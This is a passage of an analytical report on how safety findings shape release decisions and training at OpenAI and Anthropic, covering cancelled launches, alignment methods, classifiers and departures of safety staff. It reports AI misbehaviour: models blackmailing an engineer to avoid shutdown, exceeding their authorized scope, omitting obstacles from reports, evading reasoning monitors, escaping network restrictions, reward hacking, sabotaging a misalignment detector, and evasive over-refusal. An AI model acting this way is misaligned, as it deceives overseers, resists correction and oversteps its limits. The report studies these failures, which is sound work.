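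Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence had also caused the trouble with the long-running model, but OpenAI can't simply train it away because it is much of what customers pay for.

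Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Jain, who holds the senior post Heidecke had left by August, spoke publicly about the decision, but it isn't known who first raised the results or who had the final say. A safety finding therefore still reached the decision-makers after that post changed hands, although the record doesn't show whether Heidecke's departure delayed or weakened other findings.

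OpenAI probably cancelled the release because of the alignment results. Hacking ability alone doesn't explain the decision well, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with hacking ability at the critical level. The escape eight days earlier may have made executives more cautious, and the company might have accepted the same scores in the spring. But OpenAI cited specific test results as its reason, and it cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference, which was an awkward time to lose a new model.

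OpenAI also had an alternative. Customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra, so the company gave up an improvement and kept the product.

OpenAI continued the 6.1 series despite the cancellation. On October 26, it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra's alignment tests included several that OpenAI had used for GPT-6 Astra, such as those involving the planted target and the automated reviewer's refusals.

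### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

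The omissions are awkward for OpenAI because it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also done worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions, but put the later model on sale. The earlier model may have done much worse, or its tendency to exceed its authority may have mattered more. OpenAI also had a partial remedy this time. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, new instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A less flattering possibility is that the company was reluctant to miss a second launch.

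Outsiders could judge between these explanations if OpenAI published the canceled model's scores and the lowest scores it would have accepted. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar," which suggests that OpenAI had a minimum standard. It would also be useful to know whether that standard was the same in November.

Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognize them and because the tasks are getting harder. He is probably right that the scores are less trustworthy than before. But that doesn't mean the model is worse, since a model can recognize a test and still behave as it would have anyway.

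Mowshowitz's criticism of the monitoring is harder to answer. In September, OpenAI warned about what would happen if models kept getting harder to monitor. OpenAI still released the next Astra, although it was harder to monitor in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks the company has no plan to fix this, although it said in September that it was investigating the cause and looking for alternatives. He acknowledges that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts.

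This decline could come to seem normal, as the erosion of the shuttle's seals did at NASA. OpenAI could decide now how often its monitors must catch serious misbehavior, and refuse to release any model whose misbehavior they catch less often than that. Otherwise, a researcher who objects to the next decline will have to explain why it matters more than the two the company has already accepted.

### Which findings changed decisions

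Government pressure is the hardest influence to assess. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests that officials did not order the delay. The day before AI executives were due at the White House, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, but only after The Wall Street Journal had published the story. The timing could have helped OpenAI look responsible, but if it had canceled the model to impress officials, it would more likely have announced the decision itself. Companies were also preparing for a voluntary federal review of new models, and their expectations of it may have influenced decisions without leaving a record.

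The evidence that alignment findings influence decisions is stronger, but in every case where one stopped or reversed something, the company had a tolerable alternative. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, do without its long-running model for a while, and keep selling GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic could retrain Claude Opus 4 before launch. None of these cases shows what a company would do if an alignment finding threatened its only competitive model.

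Companies acted when they could point to something a model had done, especially if it had done it more often than its predecessor. They were less willing to act on a tester's unease or on evidence that future misbehavior would be harder to detect. Problems with monitorability are especially easy to put off, because a model that is hard to monitor may work well at launch and cause harm only later, if it does something serious and nobody notices.

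There is little information about who brought safety findings to decision-makers. OpenAI did not name the testers who doubted GPT-4o or the staff who noticed the long-running model's behavior, and it seldom says who argued for a decision. The table therefore mostly lists groups rather than individuals.

| Model | Finding | Who carried it | Decision and aftermath | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
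| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The update "felt" off, but its measured results were good | Expert testers | OpenAI released it, then restored the old version; behavior became a reason to block launches | Problems in public use; the earlier warning failed |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | An early version deceived people at high rates | Apollo Research and Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic retrained the model before release | Alignment, though Apollo's advice may not have been needed |
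| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking abilities; the 24-hour review missed rare reckless behavior | Anthropic's staff | Selected organizations got access; a safer version followed in June | Hacking abilities |
| OpenAI's long-running model, by July 2026 | It broke restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed | Staff monitoring its internal use | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new tests and monitoring | Alignment failures in actual use |
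| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | Models in a hacking test compromised Hugging Face | OpenAI's security and research staff | A two-week pause and tighter security | An incident affecting another company |
| Astra before release, August 2026 | It might have critical hacking abilities | Staff running capability tests | OpenAI delayed development and release while it added safeguards | Hacking abilities |
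| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Better behavior, but reasoning that was harder to monitor | OpenAI's researchers and outside testers | OpenAI released it with wider monitoring | Good alignment scores outweighed the warning |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | A research model got past its network restrictions | The monitoring system and the staff who checked its alert | A pause until October 1, while other releases continued | An incident inside the company |
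| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It did worse at staying within its authority and reporting its actions | OpenAI's researchers; Jain in public | OpenAI canceled the release | Alignment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | More omitted obstacles, and better evasion of monitors in some tests | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI released it, with instructions in Codex to reduce the omissions | The findings did not stop the release |

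## Alignment methods adopted in production training

Method adoption can change a product without anyone delaying a launch. The best-known example reached OpenAI's customers before ChatGPT existed.

### Learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which doesn't teach it to do what a user wants. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice answers, as if it were continuing an exam. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in three steps:

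1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each request. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model toward higher scores.

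Contractors preferred a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it was no less biased.

The method was easy to argue for because it gave customers a better product and the feedback training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The one drawback was that early versions did worse on some academic tests, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and they removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step.

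Training with a reward model is commercially appealing, but the reward model is trained to predict what people approve of, which can differ from what is good for them. GPT-4o's sycophancy later showed this difference.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method of reinforcement learning from human feedback in June 2017, after trying it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls InstructGPT the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. OpenAI released a test version in January 2021, but had trained it only on answers written by contractors. InstructGPT became the default for OpenAI's business customers in January 2022, four and a half years after the first paper. Much of that time passed before OpenAI had any language model to sell, so the delay is weak evidence of resistance inside the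 company.

### Training on written principles

Human feedback made OpenAI's models more useful, but Anthropic found that it could also make a model evasive. Anthropic's contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the model often refused to discuss controversial topics. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human judgments of harm with about ten written principles.

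In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback," Anthropic researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful. When they asked it how to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it explained how. They then told the model to criticize its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it, and they trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced contractors' rankings of which answers were less harmful. People still judged which answers were helpful.

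At a given level of helpfulness, contractors rated the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm. It also explained its refusals instead of dodging the question. The method made it easier for Anthropic to change the model's behavior, since the company could edit a sentence and rerun the process without collecting thousands of new judgments.

Anthropic began training its Claude models this way in 2023, and Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* puts the unveiling in March, about three months after the paper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the paper's 51 authors, so the finding hardly needed to be passed on to the company's leadership. The constitution has since grown from a list of rules into a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why, and now has a larger role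 in training.

In the original method, the principles shape the training examples, but the model never learns their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text itself. Researchers give a reasoning model the relevant safety policy, collect answers in which it reasons about that policy, then delete the policy from the examples. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the policy without seeing it. In a final stage, a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers.

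In one example, a user sent an encoded request for a payment method that the police could not trace. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the request, recognized the trick, and refused. It resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Customers find such needless refusals irritating. o1's training process needed no human-written answers.

OpenAI published the method on December 20, 2024, at least two weeks after it released the product, since its *o1 system card* (2024) is dated December 5.

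### An audit that changed training

An alignment audit looks for bad behavior that nobody has specifically predicted. In the automated version, one model tests another in many invented situations, and a model scores the results. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a related exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into it. Two months later, Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment in a system card for the first time, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic (2026) included another for Claude Opus 4.6, so the audit has become a regular part of release review.

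The first audit also led to changes in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the audit revealed several problems, including what they call agentic misalignment. In one fictional scenario, a model learned that a company planned to shut it down, and it had the chance to blackmail the engineer responsible. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*.

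Kutasov and colleagues traced the problem mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chat, while the scenarios had the model acting on its own with tools such as email. They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4:

| Added training | Rate of misbehavior in three test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
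| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who has an ethical dilemma | About 3%, with a small fraction of the data |

The last remedy is the most interesting because the advice is very different from the test, so a model that improves on the test has probably learned something more general. Every new Claude model since Opus 4.5 has received this kind of training, and Anthropic published the methods only afterward.

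Training a model on scenarios similar to a test lowered its rate of misbehavior on that test but not on others, which hid the problem from the people looking for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Adopting an alignment method in training can damage release review if the model is trained on the same tasks used to test it. In the invented case, if the training team had trained the coding model on the researcher's 500 impossible tasks, her figure might have fallen from 6% to zero, and the advisers would have learned nothing from it. She could protect her test by keeping some tasks secret from the training team, though this would make her less helpful to her colleagues.

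Audits also miss problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behavior, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules.

### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the supplied test but fails on everything else. Anthropic found that a model that learns to do this can start misbehaving in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive people about its goals. When asked to help with the safety study itself, the model deliberately wrote a weak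 tool for detecting misalignment.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the misalignment, while strictly instructing it not to cheat made the misalignment worse. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions also learns to disobey, which doesn't happen when cheating is permitted.

In inoculation prompting, researchers ask for bad behavior in the training prompts, then leave the request out when people use the model. Two groups, one publishing through Anthropic, described the method in October 2025, and Anthropic credits the other group with the name. Before the end of that year, Anthropic was using it in production Claude training as a backstop against cheating that other checks had missed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview among the models trained with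 it.

The quick adoption is easy to understand, since the method mostly requires changing text in the training prompts. The evidence that it works is mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that inoculated models that cheated were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. But *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, which used more realistic examples of cheating in training, found no prompt that cleanly reduced the misalignment.

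The bad behavior can also return. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by the group that named the method, reports that an instruction such as "You are evil" easily brought it back. Instructions about writing code, even secure code, also brought it back to some degree in models trained on insecure code.

Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English request with an invented token, a unit of text that users cannot type, and removing the token before release. On their main tasks, typing the original request produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after a standard form of inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after theirs. Their version did not work for sycophancy or harassment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues still recommend inoculation, but only along with closely inspecting the training tasks and monitoring what models do in them.

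### Classifiers that became cheaper

Some safeguards run on every request after release, so their costs continue as long as customers use the model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers, mainly to stop people from getting dangerous help. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid.

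*Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that reviews the overhead of such safeguards, gives the original results for constitutional classifiers. In a test with 10,000 attempts to get around Claude's rules, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the researchers estimated this overhead from 1,000 real exchanges with Claude.

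Anthropic published these results in January 2025 and deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 that May. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), described a design that needs less compute. A probe checks every exchange using numbers the main model already computes, which adds almost no compute, and only suspicious exchanges go to a full classifier. If one exchange in 100 is sent on, screening takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on all of them.

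The new design was also harder to fool than the small classifier alone. A probe and a classifier are less likely to make the same mistake than two classifiers are.

Anthropic now puts the overhead at roughly 1%. For a company that spends $100 million a month running its models, the overhead would drop from about $24 million a month to $1 million. Somebody would have to defend the higher cost at every budget meeting, but the company could easily keep paying the lower one after the person who proposed it had left.

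### A method with no clear destination

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported on training models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals that their developers and users don't share. They adapted deliberative alignment to teach models rules against covert action. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which could explain part of the improvement.

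It is unclear whether OpenAI trained any product with rules against covert action. It already used deliberative alignment in its reasoning models, so adding the rules would have been fairly easy. They could explain the alignment gains OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, but so could better training data or fewer opportunities to cheat. OpenAI could settle the question by naming the method and publishing results for models trained with and without it.

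### How long adoption took

| Method | First paper | First documented production use | Lag | Main attraction or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | InstructGPT as default, January 2022 | About four and a half years | Customers strongly preferred it |
| Constitutional training | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | About three months | Fewer human judgments and less evasion |
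| Deliberative alignment | December 20, 2024 | o1, by December 5, 2024 | Used first | Fewer needless refusals |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About four months | High running cost at first |
| Alignment audits | March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About two months | Staff time and computing before a release |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude training, by the end of 2025 | Under three months | Almost free |
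| Ethical advice and reasoning | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Used first | Small amounts of training data |
| Anti-scheming training | September 2025 | None clearly identified | Unknown | May make tests harder to interpret |

The lag between a method's publication and its use in production training has become much shorter, but publication dates can understate how long adoption takes. A company that uses a method before describing it publicly may have spent a year arguing about it internally. The short lags also come from companies adopting their own research, and their training teams probably heard about the results long before the public did.

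### Whether methods travel with people

Companies usually publish system cards under their own names, so it is hard to compare a card's authors with a paper's. Authorship overlaps considerably among research papers. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped write both the 2017 paper on human feedback and the InstructGPT paper, and Leike also co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, later worked on constitutional training at Anthropic.

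Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, on constitutional training at Anthropic, and on the 2026 study of how to teach Claude to explain its values. Leike also co-wrote the 2026 study. Johannes Heidecke and Saachi Jain, who have both headed safety systems at OpenAI, co-wrote the company's deliberative alignment paper.

The same people appear on many of the papers, which suggests that people carry methods between research and production, as laboratory studies would predict. This is weak evidence, because the field is small and the names would recur even if the training teams had learned everything by reading. Outsiders have also reproduced and modified inoculation prompting from published descriptions.

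By the time the InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022, Askell had moved to Anthropic and Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI kept using human feedback without them, which is some evidence that a company can keep using a method after its inventors leave. An inventor's departure may also help a competitor adopt the method.

### Cost, benefit and the size of the risk

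Companies probably don't choose alignment methods mainly by the size of the risk, since the first one to reach a product made a writing assistant follow instructions. Training on human feedback spread because it helped sell products. Constitutional training saved labor, and deliberative alignment reduced complaints about refusals. Customers would not notice any benefit from inoculation prompting, but it is so easy to add that a training team can adopt it as a precaution.

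The expensive safeguards fit this explanation less well. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Opus 4 as part of the stricter protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's monitoring of Astra also required significant computing power. In both cases the risk was large, and the company's written rules made release conditional on adequate safeguards, so it could not have sold the product without them.

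Training teams therefore seem to adopt methods voluntarily based on cost and benefit, while a large risk matters mostly when a rule or an incident makes the company respond to it. The evidence is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, since companies seldom announce that they rejected a safety method because it was expensive. Cost can also depend on risk, as when Anthropic's existing commitment to using classifiers gave its researchers a reason to make them cheaper.

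### What companies study and neglect

Companies can adopt only methods that someone has developed, so what they choose to research also matters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. It classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. These made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

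The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. About 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, compared with 6% at the universities. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted nine company papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and two on copyright. They counted only six on a group of behaviors that included sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking, in a period that ended a month before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

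Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from the models themselves. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads patients or encourages dependence, especially since it could help someone suing the company. By contrast, a paper on a better training method improves the company's reputation, and the method may improve its next model.

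The count covers only published work, and a keyword search of titles and abstracts identified the high-stakes papers. The search must have missed some relevant studies. Even the final InstructGPT paper seems to be missing from the data, although an earlier version is there. Only four papers dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies run on a huge number of requests every day. Companies have presumably studied these systems much more than that but not published most of the results.

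## Interviews and accounts from insiders

Papers and system cards seldom reveal who argued for a decision or who lost the argument. Employees know more about this, and some have described it in interviews or public statements. Most of them volunteered to talk, so it is hard to know how typical their experiences are.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

The earliest interview studies cover staff who worked on problems such as bias in AI products, before alignment research affected many releases. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organizations in late 2019, finding some of them through earlier participants. Fourteen worked on these problems alone, and 11 did so on top of their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model due for release, and the company formed a full-time team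 only after seeing their results. One person sent screenshots of bad outputs to colleagues whose support would matter.

These people were champions, and often the only carriers. Some had left their organizations within about a year of the interviews.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but the ethics staff generally couldn't require changes and had to rely on personal relationships. Dave (all interviewees' names are pseudonyms) asked around to find out whose opinion counted on a product team, so that he could get that person to attend when he presented results. Kate rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product, which is similar to the translation Allen's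 gatekeepers did.

Reorganizations kept breaking up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. An ethics worker who depends on a friendly product manager has to start again when either of them moves, while a written procedure can stay in place through a reorganization.

The staff also took most of the risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch someday and have to blow the whistle without protection. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch.

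Ethics staff can describe only their own side of the process. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team and denied that ethical problems came up near launches. Academics had publicly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias several times. Siva may have been protecting his employer, or nobody may ever have brought him such a problem. In that second case, the channel for raising ethical problems had failed without his noticing.

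Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors reported making recommendations that nobody carried out. That sounds worse than it is, since the 80% would include an auditor who had 50 of 51 recommendations carried out.

Both studies now mainly describe past conditions. Frontier AI companies have rules that require some safety tests before a release, whereas most of the ethics workers in these studies had to ask to be heard. Companies do still have launch deadlines and reorganizations.

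### What frontier researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, and another four used to.

Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether companies would sell models that can speed up AI research or keep them for their own use. The paper's summary reports that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected such models to stay increasingly inside companies or governments. But in the detailed results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The figures may differ because Field and colleagues counted answers to slightly different questions or read ambiguous answers differently. One researcher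 developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

In 12 interviews, people mentioned that rivals could use a released model to catch up. In ten, they raised the shortage of computing power, because a company can't use the same chips for customers and for its own research at the same time. As a reason to release models, people in ten interviews pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

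If a company never sells a model, it has no launch to delay and less reason to publish a system card. A safety finding could then affect only the company's decisions about internal use, where no customer would notice a missing safeguard. Not all companies are withholding their models. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

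The frontier researchers also said colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves. One was impressed that leaders brought up the dangers on their own and encouraged staff to think about them. Such openness probably makes it easier to raise a bad result, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will act on it. Merck's scientists also wrote frankly to each other about Vioxx and heart attacks.

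### Who has held the safety posts

Successions in senior safety posts leave a public record, so they are easier to check than anyone's impression of the culture.

| Post | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | 2023 to October 2024 |
| | Jared Kaplan | From October 2024 |
| Head of safety systems, OpenAI | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 |
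| | Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim head |
| Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to spring 2025 |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 |

Anthropic's handover from McCandlish to Kaplan left no gap. McCandlish was staying on as chief technology officer when the company announced Kaplan's appointment, so Kaplan could still ask him about the reasons for his decisions. Anthropic also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams involved, which would make the work less dependent on one person. However, both officers were co-founders, who are unlikely to resign suddenly but have an unusually large stake in the company's success.

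Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covered Candela stepping down as head of OpenAI's Preparedness team. The team then seems to have gone about ten months without a publicly named head, while OpenAI continued to release models. By summer 2026 the team was reportedly gone, though OpenAI disputed this.

The handover of the safety-systems post went more smoothly. Jain had already led safety teams at OpenAI, according to Gizmodo, which made her the kind of successor who did best in the software studies. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Chen wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team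 inside research has less independence and less power to block a product.

Early involvement and independence both have some support from elsewhere. The ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had better experiences when product teams consulted them early, and NASA separated its technical authority from its programs after two disasters. Early involvement probably matters more for getting methods adopted, and independence for reviewing releases. A company could place researchers in the training teams and still have someone outside those teams judge the final results.

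### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Fortune (2025), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over priorities for quite some time. Sutskever did not publicly criticize the company's approach to safety.

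Obsolete cites reporting that the team never received the promised computing power. If that is right, the channel was weak before the team's leaders resigned. The claim is also more informative than a complaint about culture, because OpenAI could disprove it by publishing how much computing power the team used.

Other departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of highly capable future AI had left by August 2024, leaving about 16. Miles Brundage resigned that October, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on preparing for such systems. His colleague Campbell then left too. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* quotes a message in which she mentioned his departure and the end of the team. A company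 that counts on someone like Campbell to replace someone like Brundage may therefore lose both.

A later team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

OpenAI continued its alignment research after closing the Superalignment team. Seven months later it published deliberative alignment, which it had already used in a product. In April 2025 it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy. That is weak evidence that closing the team did harm, because Superalignment worked mostly on problems with future systems and might not have tested that update anyway. OpenAI more likely lost research that would have become useful years later, which release records cannot show.

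### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned in early September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first."

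Coxon's post attracted enormous attention, but it contains little about how findings reach decisions. His four months in a training job would not have shown him much of release review. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually lead it to skip steps in its oversight.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. He still held equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticized that company too.

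Two current employees backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI, wrote that employees' worry increased with seniority.

If Marks is right, Anthropic's executives have already heard the general warning and decided to continue. A better messenger would then make little difference, because the disagreement is over how the company should respond to a danger everyone acknowledges. But a specific finding about one model could still fail to reach the executives.

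Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This only partly answers Coxon, who was objecting to the race itself.

His resignation is hard to connect to any later test or release decision. OpenAI paused training and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra within about three weeks, but it cited a containment failure and poor test results. Earlier that summer, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Nolan considers such concerns part of the reason for the summer's pauses. OpenAI attributed its August pause to the Hugging Face incident, so the letter may have eased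 a decision that the company would have made anyway.

### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson was much closer to release review. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his resignation essay, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken in an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. The company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. In three and a half years, he had not met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wrote that staff were too rushed to consider major changes and concluded that the pressure for safety had to come from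 outside.

OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Outsiders can check some of what Robinson wrote. He described a training run that continued for two and a half hours after an alarm, and OpenAI's own account of the September incident gives the same delay. OpenAI also acknowledged in September that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, so the company knew his main argument before he resigned. He and OpenAI mostly disagreed about how urgently to act on it. His remark about colleagues' experience covers only the people he met.

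OpenAI kept publishing safety reports after he left, with an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The system card included unfavorable alignment results, so his departure evidently didn't stop OpenAI from publishing bad news. It could still have changed the reports in ways that only someone who saw the drafts would notice. For example, there may no longer be anyone who insists on putting the worst result near the beginning.

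OpenAI invited outside assessors to work on site that November and described a faster way to stop research jobs. Both steps fit Robinson's recommendations, but the company had been tightening its controls since the summer, so there is little evidence here that he influenced them much.

Shortly before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, the remaining researchers may have become more careful about discussing results informally, which is how many findings spread.

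### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in protest are much more likely to make news than people who are content. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, of whom 20 are seriously unhappy. If 30% of the unhappy ones leave and speak publicly, but only 2% of the others comment publicly, outsiders will hear from about six critics and one or two defenders. About 80% of the public accounts will be critical, even though only 20% of the researchers are seriously unhappy. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content even as several safety researchers left.

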